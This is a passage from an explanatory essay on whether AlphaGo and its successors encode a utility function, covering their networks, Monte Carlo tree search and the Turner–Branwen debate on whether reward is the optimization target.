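# Does AlphaGo's Policy Encode a Utility Function?

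## What are the parts of AlphaGo, and where could a utility function be?

AlphaGo is a program built by Google DeepMind that plays the board game Go. In October 2015 it beat Fan Hui, then the European champion, by five games to none, becoming the first program to beat a professional on the full-sized board without a handicap. A stronger version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in March 2016. DeepMind followed it with AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, which learned Go without any human games. All of these programs combine a search that looks ahead from the current position with neural networks that learned from very many games. Part of what the networks learned is a policy, which is a rule that assigns a probability to each legal move in a given position.

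AlphaGo plays to win, so it is natural to describe it as having a goal. Decision theorists usually represent a goal as a utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes such that an agent's choices maximize the expected number. People disagree about whether AlphaGo has such a function and, if so, where it is. Some think the learned policy has its own, others think only the search has one, and others doubt that the term means much when applied to a policy. Much of the disagreement comes from ambiguous terms, since "AlphaGo's policy" can refer to several different networks, and people often use "utility", "value" and "reward" interchangeably.

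In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19 × 19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a chain, and a player who fills the last empty point next to an enemy chain captures it. The game ends when both players pass, and whoever holds more of the board wins. White gets 7.5 extra points for moving second, and the half point rules out ties. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang et al., January 2016), the paper that introduced AlphaGo, estimates that there are about 250 legal moves per position and about 150 moves per game. That makes roughly 10^360 possible sequences of moves, too many for any program to check. A program therefore has to estimate which moves deserve attention and how good a position is before the game has ended.

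### Reward, value and utility

Reward is the number that a training process assigns to events. AlphaGo's reward is zero at every step until the game ends, then +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. The margin of victory doesn't affect it. AlphaGo won its first formal game against Fan Hui by 2.5 points, and under this rule a win by fifty would have earned the same +1.

Value is a forecast of reward. Silver and colleagues define the value of a position *s* under a policy *p* as the expected final result *z* if both players choose all their remaining moves according to *p*:

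v(s) = E[ z | position s, all later moves drawn from p ]

So a position has no value until somebody specifies who will be playing. Suppose Black has exactly one winning move and it is hard to see. Between two perfect players the position is worth +1 to Black. Between two weak players who find the move three times in ten, and lose otherwise, it is worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. The reward for winning is the same in both cases, and so is Black's wish to win. What differs is the forecast. (There is also an *optimal* value, the result under perfect play by both sides, which for Go nobody can compute.)

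Utility is a different kind of thing again, because it represents preferences. It needs no training process at all: an economist can assign a utility function to a shopper. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the standard justification in 1947. They considered an agent choosing between lotteries, meaning gambles with known probabilities over some set of outcomes, and imposed four conditions on the agent's preferences:

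- The agent can rank any two lotteries, ties allowed.
- The rankings never run in a circle.
- If A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, never changes which of the two is better.

If an agent meets all four, there is a function *u* on outcomes such that the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has the higher expected *u*. The function is unique up to scale and origin. Multiplying it by any positive number and adding any constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, gives a function that describes the same preferences.

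The theorem concerns the agent's preferences and puts no condition on the mechanism that produces them, so people might mean two different things by "utility function." An *explicit* utility function is a scoring rule that the running program computes and uses to compare its options. An *as-if* utility function is one that an observer fits to the program's behavior, whether or not the program computes such a function.

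Go is an unusually easy case for the theorem, because if one counts only who won, there are just two outcomes. Every lottery then comes down to a single number, the probability *q* of winning, and its expected utility is

q · u(win) + (1 − q) · u(loss) = u(loss) + q · [u(win) − u(loss)]

For an agent that prefers winning, the bracket is positive, so the expression increases only with *q*. Any utilities for win and loss rank lotteries the same way, as long as the utility of winning is larger. Every agent that prefers winning therefore has the same utility function up to scale and origin, so these agents cannot differ in their attitude to risk. Each maximizes expected utility by maximizing its chance of winning.

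If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, a player who wins with probability *q* has an expected score of 2*q* − 1. AlphaGo's internal figures use this scale. For example, the 2016 program resigns when its best available move averages below −0.8, which corresponds to a 10% chance of winning.

When there are more than two possible outcomes, knowing the order in which an agent prefers them no longer fixes its utility function. Chess has draws, and the theorem leaves open where a draw falls between a loss and a win. Suppose an agent scores a win at 1 and a loss at −1, and must choose between a certain draw and a gamble with a 55% chance of a win and a 45% chance of a loss. The gamble is worth 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10. An agent that scores a draw at 0 takes the gamble, and one that scores it at 0.5 takes the draw, though both prefer winning to drawing and drawing to losing. The same problem would arise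 in Go for an agent that cared about the margin of victory. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) suggest in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that the binary result may make Go easier for neural networks to learn. The binary result matters more for the question about utility, because if AlphaGo prefers winning and no other outcomes count, that preference fixes its whole utility function. It is still disputed whether the program has this function and, if so, in which part.

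### The networks of 2016

The 2016 program has four main learned parts, and three of them are policies.

DeepMind's team first trained a 13-layer network to imitate human players. They used about 30 million positions from games played by strong amateurs on the KGS Go server, and trained the network to give high probability to the move the human made. On positions held out from training, it picked the human's move 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier system from another group. This training doesn't use the result of the game, so the loser's moves count as much as the winner's.

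Then they copied this network and improved the copy by self-play. The copy played games against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, and after each game the team adjusted its weights ρ in the direction

Δρ ∝ z · ∂ log p(a|s) / ∂ρ

where *z* is the result, +1 or −1, for the player who made move *a* in position *s*. In words, all the moves of a won game become more probable and all the moves of a lost game less so. That is a crude way to assign credit, since a won game can contain terrible moves, but over enough games the errors average out. (On a second pass the team subtracted a forecast of the result from *z*, so that a move got credit only for a result better than expected. This helped a little.) Of the three policies in the 2016 program, this is the only one that its designers trained on winning.

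The third policy is small and fast. It uses local patterns of stones around the candidate move and the previous move, and it matches human moves only 24.2% of the time. But it picks a move in 2 microseconds, while the big network takes 3 milliseconds, so the program can use it to play from a given position to the end of the game. A quick game like this is called a rollout.

The remaining part is the value network, which takes a position and outputs one number, an estimate of the expected result. The team first trained it on the human games, but successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share one result, so the network memorized the games instead of learning to judge positions. Its squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. The team then trained it on 30 million new positions, each from a separate self-play game, and the two errors were nearly equal, at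 0.226 and 0.234.

In each of those games, the self-play policy chose the moves for both sides after the sampled position. The network therefore estimates the expected result if that policy plays both sides for the rest of the game. This can differ from the result under perfect play and from the result when AlphaGo plays with its search. Silver and colleagues would prefer to use the optimal value function, but they use the value function of their strongest policy as a substitute.

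### The search

To choose a move, AlphaGo runs a Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which builds a tree of possible continuations and spends more simulations on promising moves. For each move *a* in a position *s*, the tree stores three numbers. P(s,a) is the prior, the probability that a policy network gave the move. N(s,a) is the visit count, the number of simulations that have gone through the move so far. Q(s,a) is the average evaluation of the positions that those simulations reached.

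Each simulation starts from the current position and descends the tree, at every step taking the move with the largest Q(s,a) + u(s,a), where

u(s,a) = c · P(s,a) · √(total visits to all moves at s) / (1 + N(s,a))

and *c* is a constant, 5 in the 2016 program. (This *u* is a bonus for exploration. By an unlucky coincidence of notation it has nothing to do with the *u* of utility theory.) The bonus is large for moves that the policy rates highly and the search has hardly tried, and it shrinks as visits accumulate. Early on, then, the policy largely decides where the search looks, and later the averages take over.

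Sooner or later the descent reaches a leaf, a position at the edge of the tree. The program evaluates it in two ways. The value network gives its estimate, and the fast policy plays a rollout to the end of the game, which the program scores as a win or a loss by the rules. The leaf's evaluation is a weighted average of the two:

V = (1 − λ) · (value network's estimate) + λ · (rollout's result)

The team set λ to 0.5. In their tests, that mixture won at least 95% of its games against versions that used only the value network or only rollouts. The program then passes V back up the path, adding one to each move's visit count and updating its average value. Once a move has been visited enough times (40 by default), the program adds the resulting position to the tree, with priors from the policy network.

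This example uses a late-game position with only three legal moves, after 100 simulations. The figures are invented except for the constants, which are AlphaGo's. All evaluations are from the point of view of the player to move.

| Move | Prior P | Visits N | Average Q | Bonus u | Q + u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 60 | 0.10 | 0.492 | 0.592 |
| B | 0.30 | 31 | 0.15 | 0.469 | 0.619 |
| C | 0.10 | 9 | −0.20 | 0.500 | 0.300 |

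The square root of 100 is 10, so the bonus for B is 5 × 0.30 × 10 / 32, or 0.469. B has the highest sum and gets the next simulation. Suppose that simulation reaches a leaf that the value network rates at 0.30, and the rollout from there ends in a loss. The leaf's evaluation is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.35. B now has 32 visits, and its average falls to (31 × 0.15 − 0.35) / 32, about 0.134. Recomputing the sums gives 0.594 for A and 0.591 for B, so this one bad result is enough to send the next simulation to A.

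If time ran out at this point, AlphaGo would play A because it has the most visits, even though B has the better average (0.134 against 0.10). Silver and colleagues explain that visit counts are less sensitive to outliers. A couple of lucky evaluations can give a move with few visits a high average, but a move collects many visits only if it continues to look good over many simulations. In its matches, the program also searched for longer whenever the most visited move didn't have the best average.

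AlphaGo compares estimates of its chance of winning, then chooses its move by visit count, which depends on both those estimates and the policy's priors.

### Which policy guided the search

The search needs a policy network for its priors, and the team had two candidates, the human-move network and the self-play network. When they played each other without search, the self-play network won more than 80% of the games. It also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program at the time, which ran 100,000 simulations per move.

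With search switched on, AlphaGo played better when its priors came from the human-move network than when they came from the self-play network, even though the self-play network was the stronger player without search. The paper's explanation is that this is "presumably because humans select a diverse beam of promising moves", whereas self-play training optimizes for the single best one. That is a guess, but the selection formula makes it plausible. A move with a prior close to zero gets almost no bonus, so a network that puts nearly all its probability on one move leaves the search little chance to discover that another is better.

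The value network, however, worked better when trained on the self-play policy's games than on the human-move policy's games. The self-play policy, which had learned to win, therefore influenced the final program only indirectly, through the value network trained to predict the outcomes of its games.

In the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, the policy network that proposed moves had learned to predict the moves of strong amateurs. Those amateurs were mostly trying to win, so good predictions of their moves will look like play aimed at winning, even though the network's training didn't use the results of games.

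### What AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero changed

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in October 2017, trains without human games. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in DeepMind's short account *AlphaGo Zero*, list the other differences from earlier versions: the program takes only the stones on the board as input, with no hand-made features, it does not use rollouts, and it has one network instead of two. Most of the network is a shared stack of layers, which feeds two small output sections. For a position s, one section gives the probabilities p of playing each of the 361 points or passing, and the other forecasts the result as a single number v between −1 and 1, so (p, v) = f(s).

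For the question about utility, the more important change is in what the policy learns from. The network starts with random weights and plays against itself, running a search of 1,600 simulations before every move. The search works much as before, with the network's *p* as the prior and its *v* as the evaluation of each leaf. When it finishes, the program turns the visit counts into probabilities:

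π(a) = N(a)^(1/τ) / Σ N(b)^(1/τ)

where the sum runs over all moves *b* and τ is a "temperature". At τ = 1 the probabilities are simply proportional to the visits, so the three moves in the example above, with 60, 32 and 9 visits, would get 0.59, 0.32 and 0.09. As τ approaches zero, all the probability goes to the most visited move. The program draws its move from π, plays the game to the end and records the result *z*. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, then adjust the weights θ to reduce the loss

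l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) · log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalizes bad forecasts of the result. The second is a cross-entropy, which is smallest when the policy's probabilities *p* equal the search's probabilities π. The third keeps the weights small to prevent overfitting, and its constant *c* is unrelated to the search's exploration constant.

The result of the game appears only in the first term. Unlike the self-play network of 2016, the policy output gets no direct reward for winning. It learns to reproduce the visit counts of a search, and winning affects it because the search evaluated positions by their forecast result. Winning also affects the policy through the layers that the two outputs share, which are most of the network's layers, since training the forecast changes them too. The improved network then guides the next round of searches, which produce better visit counts, and so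 on. Silver and colleagues describe the search as a "policy improvement operator" because it takes in a policy and returns a stronger one. Training then teaches the network to give in one pass the answer that the search reached by longer computation, which is usually called distillation.

After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. For comparison, the team also trained a network of the same design on human moves. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network did (54.3% against 49.0%), but it played worse when combined with search. The two policies had learned different things, as one would expect from their training targets.

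AlphaZero extends the method from Go to chess and shogi (Japanese chess), with the same loss function. Chess and shogi allow draws, which the designers scored as 0, halfway between a loss and a win. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, December 2018) describes the change as one from optimizing the probability of winning to optimizing the expected outcome. The two objectives are equivalent in Go, where a game can only be won or lost, but not in chess. By choosing 0, the designers in effect decided that a certain draw is exactly as good as an even chance of winning or losing.

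Two versions in between combine features of both designs. The program that beat Lee Sedol was mostly like the 2015 one, but its value network learned from fast games that AlphaGo played against itself using search, so it predicted results for a player that searches. AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online in January 2017, used the later algorithm but started training from human data and kept the rollouts.

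"AlphaGo's policy" may therefore refer to any of these:

| Policy | What it learned from | What it does during play |
|---|---|---|
| Human-move network, 2016 | Moves of strong amateurs | Supplies priors to the search |
| Self-play network, 2016 | Wins and losses | Nothing directly; the value network forecasts its games |
| Fast rollout policy, 2016 | Human moves, through local patterns | Plays games out from the leaves |
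| Policy output of AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero | Visit counts of the search | Supplies priors to the search |

Of these policies, only the last learned to approximate a search. An argument that the policy has absorbed the search's objective, because it learned to copy the search's outputs, can therefore apply to AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, but not to the network that proposed moves against Fan Hui. Any of these policies can also play without search, as a "raw network" that makes its own preferred move. AlphaGo Zero's raw network plays well, though far below the level of the full program.

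### Where a utility function could be

There are four candidates, and each has some feature that a utility function ought to have.

The terminal scoring rule takes a finished game and returns +1 or −1, so in form it is a function from outcomes to numbers. Programmers wrote it, so it needed no training, and the same rule is used both to generate rewards in training and during play. The 2016 program applies it at the end of every rollout. AlphaGo Zero applies it during a search only when a simulation reaches the end of the game, which rarely happens early in a game.

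In the 2016 program, the value network and the rollout each supply half of a leaf's evaluation. In AlphaGo Zero, the value network supplies all of it, unless the simulation reaches the end of the game. The network scores unfinished positions rather than outcomes, and it learned to forecast results for particular players.

The program compares the averages in the tree, the Q values in the selection formula, when it decides which move to look at next. Each average belongs to one move in one position. As the game goes on, the search computes new averages, keeping the part of the tree below the move it played and discarding the rest.

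The policy network outputs probabilities for moves and doesn't score outcomes. If it has a utility function, that function must either be somewhere in the network's weights or be one that an observer could fit to the network's choices. The objection to the second option is that any policy will fit some utility function.

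## Does AlphaGo with its search maximize the chance of winning?

AlphaGo plays far better with its policy network, which predicts the moves people usually play, than without it. faul sname (2023) raised this as a puzzle in *Is AlphaGo actually a consequentialist utility maximizer?*, a post on the online forum LessWrong. On faul sname's reading, the value network and the rollouts act as an expected-utility maximizer, since they estimate what a move will lead to, while the policy network just matches patterns. A program that can estimate its chance of winning, and look ahead to improve the estimate, seems to have little need for such a network if its strength comes from reasoning about consequences.

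The evidence is a tournament in which Silver and colleagues tested versions of the 2016 program with different parts removed. Every version had five seconds per move on the same hardware. Their ratings are on the Elo scale, where a gap of 230 points means the stronger player wins 79% of games.

| Version | Elo |
|---|---|
| Policy network, value network and rollouts (full program) | 2890 |
| Policy network and rollouts | 2416 |
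| Policy network and value network | 2177 |
| Value network and rollouts | 2077 |
| Value network only | 1655 |
| Policy network alone, with no search | 1517 |
| Rollouts only | 1457 |

Removing the policy network lowers AlphaGo's Elo rating by 813 points, more than removing the rollouts (713) or the value network (474). With a gap of 813 points, the stronger player is expected to win about 99% of games.

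The versions without the policy network still take their priors from a small pattern-matching policy, similar to the one that plays the rollouts but with a few more features. So the 813 points measure the difference between a good policy and a crude one at a fixed thinking time. The version without the policy network lost even though its value network had all eight graphics processors instead of six.

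The policy network alone, with no search, won 48% of its games against the version with search, value network and rollouts but no policy network. Based on their ratings, the expected figure was about 4%. The ratings pool results against many opponents, and playing strength in Go evidently can't always be measured on one scale.

### Moves worth playing and moves worth searching

AlphaGo probably uses a policy network mainly to reduce the computation its search needs. With about 250 legal moves per position, looking at every line takes 250 evaluations for one move ahead, 62,500 for two and more than 15 million for three. If a policy picks out five plausible moves per position, the same depths take 5, 25 and 125 evaluations. The program could instead run the value network on every legal move and search the ones that score best, but that takes hundreds of network evaluations per position, while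 the policy network needs one.

A reply in the thread points out that the best moves to *search* need not be the moves that look most likely to win. Suppose a quiet move is worth 0.10, and a sacrifice that works one time in five is worth 0.9 when it works and −0.8 when it doesn't. Without search, the networks' outputs don't distinguish the two cases, and playing the sacrifice blind is worth 0.2 × 0.9 − 0.8 × 0.8 = −0.46 on average. If search reveals whether the sacrifice works, the program can play it when it does and the quiet move when it doesn't, for an average of 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. Searching the sacrifice therefore raises the expected value by 0.16, even though a player who couldn't look ahead shouldn't play it.

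So a good prior for a search isn't just a ranking of moves by estimated value. This also helps with the puzzle about consequences, because someone who maximizes expected utility with limited time has to choose what to think about, and a learned habit can be a good way to choose.

The thread contains errors about how the 2016 policy came to have this property. The policy network learned only from human games, as one commenter pointed out, but faul sname's summary adds a second stage in which it imitated the self-play network. The reply about moves worth searching also says that AlphaGo's policy trained on how much the search had explored each move, which is true of AlphaGo Zero and its successors but not of the 2016 network.

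Nobody in the thread settled whether the policy network would still matter with much more computation. One commenter guessed that a version without it would win if given about forty times as much search. Another expected the version with the policy network to win anyway, reasoning that DeepMind would have tried the alternative. Neither commenter tested this. The tournament shows that the policy affects how well AlphaGo maximizes under a time limit, but not that the policy gives the program a second goal.

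### Turner and Branwen on AlphaZero

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, and Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, argued more sharply about whether the complete program has even one goal, and whether that goal is the reward.

Its background is Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. The essay defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that gets a lot of reward and, when it can have only one, reliably chooses reward over completing the task. For example, a reward optimizer that had been rewarded for eating pizza would choose the reward over the pizza. Turner argues that training by reward doesn't generally produce such agents. In a passage that *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* quotes, he says that reward has the effect of "chiseling cognition into the agent's network" and shouldn't be understood as any kind of utility function.

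In the 2016 self-play network, for example, the result of each game scaled the adjustments to the weights, but the network never received that result as an input and never compared moves by how much reward they would bring. A later note limits the essay's argument to this kind of training, naming the REINFORCE algorithm, which DeepMind used to train the self-play network. The argument therefore doesn't cover AlphaGo's search.

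Branwen raised that limit in the comments on Turner (2024), *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*. He complained that Turner treated AlphaZero as an annoying exception, when we should expect capable systems to plan and search. Turner replied that his claim holds for AlphaZero too. The program learns an evaluator from a reward signal and then runs a search on that evaluator, but in his view this doesn't make the trained system as a whole optimize the reward, care about it, or do its best to get it. He said it might instead pursue something that went along with reward in training, such as winning, capturing pieces or "something stranger". He would agree that the reward is the target if most of the optimizing came from a search on the reward itself.

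Branwen answered that it does mean all of those things, because MCTS is optimal in the limit. If the tree is expanded far enough, it becomes the true game tree, with the true reward at every end, and the evaluator's mistakes no longer affect the result. If the evaluator overrates capturing pieces, the search will reach positions where capturing loses and will stop choosing it there. The network, he said, only reduces the amount of search needed. He found it baffling that an evaluator's errors should count against the system having the reward as its goal, when more search keeps correcting them toward the reward.

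Both of them make claims that one can check, at least in part.

### What the convergence result requires

Branwen relies on a result stated by Silver and colleagues, that as the number of simulations grows without limit, MCTS converges to optimal play and its evaluations converge to the optimal value function. They credit this to Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári, who in 2006 introduced a version of the search called UCT. AlphaGo's selection formula differs from UCT's because it includes the policy's prior, but there is reason to expect the same convergence.

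Start with a position one move from the end. Every move leads to a finished game, which the program scores by the rules, so the averages for these moves are exact. The search still spends some simulations on inferior moves, but a shrinking share. Suppose a move's average is below the best one by a gap Δ. The search visits it only while its bonus is large enough to close the gap, which keeps its visits *n* to roughly

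n ≤ c · P · √N / Δ

where *N* is the total number of visits to the position. With the 2016 constant *c* = 5, a prior *P* of 0.3 and a gap of 0.1, that is at most 15√N. This comes to 15% of the visits when *N* is 10,000 and 1.5% when *N* is a million. The position's overall average therefore approaches the value of its best move. The same reasoning then applies to the position before it, and so on back to the current move.

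Those averages still include the network's estimates. But the network evaluates each position only once, when the search first reaches it. A finite game has finitely many positions, so the true results eventually far outnumber the estimates.

This argument needs a finite game, a simulator that follows the real rules, and a prior above zero for every legal move. AlphaGo more or less has all three. The argument also needs unlimited simulations, and when they are limited, the priors matter a great deal. Suppose a position has a winning move with a low prior and another move with a prior of 0.9 and a steady average value of 0.3, and untried moves count as 0. If the winning move has a prior of 1%, the search first tries it after about 170 simulations. If the prior is 0.01%, that takes about 380,000. With AlphaGo Zero's training budget of 1,600 simulations per move, the search would never try the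 winning move if its prior was under about 0.2%. Branwen is right that the search would eventually try a good move despite a low prior, but that may not happen at any point in an actual game.

### What the search maximizes on a real budget

The value network's errors also persist under any realistic amount of search, except near the end of the game. A tree of 1,600 positions can cover every line about six moves deep if it considers three moves per turn. The actual search is less even and follows promising lines further, but in the opening of a 150-move game, almost none of its simulations will reach a finished board. The value network, rather than the rule that defines winning, therefore scores nearly every leaf.

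This reverses near the end of a game. With six points left to fill, and ignoring captures and passes, there are only 720 possible orders of play, so a search of 1,600 simulations can work out the true result. The same program therefore goes from maximizing a learned forecast to maximizing the actual outcome as the game runs out of moves.

Looking ahead does correct some errors long before that. If the network overrates a position because it misses an immediate capture, the search reaches the position after the capture and revises the estimate. Unrelated errors at different leaves also partly cancel in the average. But if the network misjudges whether a large group of stones can survive, and neither player has reason to play near that group for fifty moves, the estimate at every leaf contains the same error, and averaging more leaves doesn't reduce it.

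Turner's concession allows for a more exact test than he or Branwen made. He would accept reward as the target if most of the optimizing came from search on the reward itself. In the 2016 program, the rollout's result makes up half of each leaf's evaluation, and that half *is* a reward, although one from a game between two weak players. And the tournament shows how much that half contributes. The version with rollouts and no value network is 239 points stronger than the version with the value network and no rollouts. By Turner's own criterion, then, the program that beat Fan Hui has a fair claim to be optimizing the reward. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero dropped the rollouts and have a much weaker claim, at least until late in the game. (The exchange was about AlphaZero, so this helps Branwen less than it might seem.)

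Branwen's strongest evidence is that AlphaGo got better at winning with nearly every increase in search, as he would predict. Silver and colleagues also measured how it improved with more hardware, at two seconds per move. The program rated 2203 with one search thread, 2665 with eight and 2890 with forty. Spread over many machines, with 64 threads and 280 graphics processors, it reached 3168. But these ratings only compare players with each other, so they don't measure how far the strongest version still was from perfect play.

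On this evidence, AlphaGo roughly maximizes its own estimate of its chance of winning. The match is only rough because it plays the move its search visited most, which may not be the move with the highest estimate. The estimate improves with more search and becomes exact when the search can reach the end of the game. I think Branwen is right that search corrects the evaluator's errors, and Turner is right about how much the evaluator still influences any move the program has time to make.

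### Giving up points when ahead

If AlphaGo maximizes an estimate of its chance of winning, it should behave differently from a program that tries to gain territory or capture stones. The difference should show most clearly when one side is well ahead. In these invented examples, the expected margin counts points won as positive and points lost as negative:

| Position | Move | Chance of winning | Expected margin |
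|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead | Solid | 99% | +1.4 |
| Ahead | Ambitious | 95% | +19.0 |
| Behind | Quiet | 2% | −3.4 |
| Behind | Invasion | 15% | −33.6 |

When ahead, a player who maximizes the chance of winning gives up points to play the solid move, while one who maximizes the margin plays the ambitious move. When behind, the first player gambles on the invasion and the second plays the quiet move. Branwen says that MCTS programs were known for both giving up points when ahead and gambling when behind. His explanation is that the search passes only wins and losses back up the tree, so the margin has no influence. He doesn't name particular games.

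Spight and Novack, in *possible to improve AlphaGo in endgame*, discuss the first habit in more detail with other Go players on the forum Life in 19x19. Spight's example is White's move 264 in the fifth game between AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, where AlphaGo chose an endgame move worth 1 point when one worth 1.25 points was available. He calls it a misstep rather than a mistake, since AlphaGo won the game and may not have lost even a point by it. He also expects that any strong program would have found the larger move if the game had depended on it, because it could read out the result so near the end.

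That example fits a program whose only objective is to win, but it isn't an example of playing safe. When every reasonable move wins, that objective doesn't favor one over another, so the program may give up points without making the win any safer.

This indifference can lose games when the estimate is wrong. A participant called lightvector explains that some programs lost games they were winning because they misjudged one part of the board, estimated that they were comfortably ahead, and gave up points elsewhere until the misjudged part decided the game. Another participant cites a game between Zen, a Japanese program, and the professional Park Junghwan. Zen was ahead by roughly the size of White's bonus. It gave up some of that lead, probably through this habit, and then lost more, partly because it evaluated some dead stones as safe in a standoff, which is the kind of persistent local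 error that a search can't average away. A mismatch over scoring rules also contributed.

A player that maximized its actual chance of winning would keep spare points as insurance against its own misjudgments. One participant suggested making the program do this by choosing the move with the larger margin whenever two moves have almost equal estimated winning chances. But lightvector reports that programmers had consistently done better by maximizing estimated wins than by maximizing any measure of points they had tried, and that reducing the misjudgments was a more efficient way to make a program stronger.

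The point-losing moves are good evidence against Turner's suggestion that the whole program might be pursuing something like captured pieces, but they are equally good evidence that it doesn't maximize its real chance of winning. According to an article from the Future of Life Institute, the best explanation of an AlphaGo move is that it will lead to a winning board later, and anyone who could predict a systematic departure from that explanation would have found an inefficiency in AlphaGo. Careless endgame play by a program that wrongly estimates that it is ahead is such a departure, and Go players had learned to expect it from Zen.

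### Optimized for, optimizing for, optimal for

Turner and Branwen disagree partly about words. Another commenter on Turner's 2024 post observes that people easily confuse three phrases. A system is *optimized for* winning if the process that produced it selected for winning. It is *optimizing for* winning if it chooses its moves by how well they help it win. It is *optimal for* winning if no other system would win more often.

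Even the 2016 version of AlphaGo was optimized for winning. The human-move network was trained without regard to who won, but the designers kept it as the source of priors because the program won more games with it. AlphaGo is not optimal, since later versions beat it. The convergence result is that its search would become optimal with unlimited simulations, which doesn't establish how well the program plays in five seconds.

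The remaining phrase is "optimizing for", and whether it applies depends largely on what the program is said to optimize for. Branwen says that AlphaZero optimizes the reward, by which he means winning. Turner lists winning among the things a system might pursue *instead* of the reward. But in Go the reward is +1 exactly when the program wins, so the program never has to choose between them, and this part of the dispute makes no difference to its moves within the game. For the same reason, Turner's pizza test can't be run on an ordinary board.

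Zen's endgame shows that it matters whether the program optimizes winning or the value network's forecast of winning. The commenter who drew this distinction says that systems such as AlphaGo contain a component that searches for actions that maximize "some learned objective". That description is accurate for most of a game and compatible with much of what both men say.

### A forecast is not a utility function

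AI researcher Beren Millidge uses the term "utility oracle" for a built-in function that gives a consistent utility to any state of the world. Go comes close to having one, because its rules are fixed and a few lines of code can determine who has won. But that code works only on finished games. The value network scores unfinished games, and Millidge notes that nothing guarantees it will have the consistency of a true utility function.

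Under the optimal value function, the value of a position equals the value of the best position that the player can move to. A network's estimates can violate this. It might assign 0.20 to a position and 0.35, for the same player, to the position after the best move. At least one of these numbers must be wrong as a forecast of perfect play. Search replaces the first number with one closer to the second, so it can be seen as correcting inconsistencies between the network's own forecasts. It can do this without ever applying the scoring rule, in which case the forecasts may be consistent and still be wrong about who is winning.

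Training ties AlphaGo's value estimates to winning. Abram Demski, who works on the theory of rational agents, compares AlphaGo to a manager who wants profit but doesn't calculate the company's total profit under every option, relying instead on a rough sense of what various things are worth. AlphaGo's value network supplies that rough sense. It had to learn it from feedback, which at some point required computing the utility of a completely specified outcome. Demski gives this as a reason people find it natural to assume that every agent must have a computable utility function, an assumption he considers a trap. The assumption holds for AlphaGo because its training needed a rule for determining who had won a finished game, even though AlphaGo Zero can play most of its opening moves without applying that rule.

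## What does a policy network keep when it is trained to copy a search?

Branwen's argument that AlphaZero aims to win applies to the network as well as the search. He describes the network as a cache of the search, a store of worked-out answers that the program can look up. If so, the raw network computes the same function as the search, but faster and with more mistakes, and it has the same target. On this view, it would be strange to say that AlphaGo Zero pursues a win when it runs 1,600 simulations per move but not when it runs none.

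The claim can only apply to networks that learned from a search, which means AlphaGo Zero and its successors. Even for these, "cache" is a loose word. An ordinary cache returns a stored answer when the same query recurs, but Go positions rarely recur after the opening, so the network has to produce moves for positions that no search has examined. We can measure how good those moves are by having the network play without search. What it could have learned is also a mathematical question, because its policy output was trained on visit counts, which don't record everything the search computed.

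### Searching now and recalling old searches

Beren Millidge's essay *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* distinguishes two ways of finding a good answer. A direct optimizer works out the best response to each situation as it arises. MCTS is a standard example because it searches from the current position before every move. An amortized optimizer learns from a collection of situations paired with good solutions, then maps a new situation straight to a solution. Building the collection takes a lot of work, but that work is spread over every later use.

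Applied to a game, the two look like this:

direct: find the move a that maximizes Q(s,a), by searching from position s

amortized: find the weights φ that minimize Σ D( π(s), f(s; φ) ), summed over the positions s in the training data

Here Q(s,a) is the search's evaluation of a move, π(s) is the set of move probabilities the search produced, f(s; φ) is the network's move probabilities, and D measures the mismatch between the two sets. Both lines contain an optimization, but the second finishes before the game starts. A raw network evaluates f once and plays the move with the highest probability, without comparing any outcomes explicitly represented in its code.

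Millidge writes that with unlimited computing power, a direct optimizer finds the optimal solution, while an amortized optimizer arrives at the best possible model of its data. So a perfect learner trained only on 1,600-simulation searches by one fixed program would reproduce those searches, errors included, without improving on them. AlphaGo Zero avoids this limit because its searches improve along with its network.

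Millidge counts AlphaGo as a hybrid with direct optimization at its core. In a commentary on the essay, the forum user DragonGod adds that an amortized system usually learns a function that some direct optimizer found by solving an objective, which is close to Branwen's idea of a cache. But Millidge differs from Branwen about targets. In his view, reward is the target of a direct optimizer, whereas an amortized agent repeats and generalizes behavior that was rewarded in the past. The distinction also came up in the comments on Turner's 2024 post, where it implies that Branwen is right about the search and Turner is right about the raw network. Whether that split is fair depends on how much of the search's objective the network keeps.

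### What visit counts contain

Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, worked out what the visit counts approximate. AlphaZero's designers had put together the rule for choosing which move to simulate next by hand. Grill and colleagues showed that the resulting visit counts come close to solving a well-defined problem, which is to find the policy y that maximizes

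Σ y(a) · Q(a) − λ · Σ p(a) · log( p(a) / y(a) )

with both sums running over the legal moves. The symbols are:

- p(a), the old policy, is the probability that the network gave move *a* before the search.
- y(a), the new policy, is the probability that *a* gets afterwards. These probabilities are positive and add up to 1.
- Q(a) is the search's average evaluation of *a*.
- λ is a positive number that sets how much it costs to depart from the old policy.

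The first sum is the expected value of a move drawn from the new policy. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It is zero when y equals p, and it grows without limit as y's probability for a move that p favored approaches zero. The new policy can therefore cut a move's probability sharply, but not to zero.

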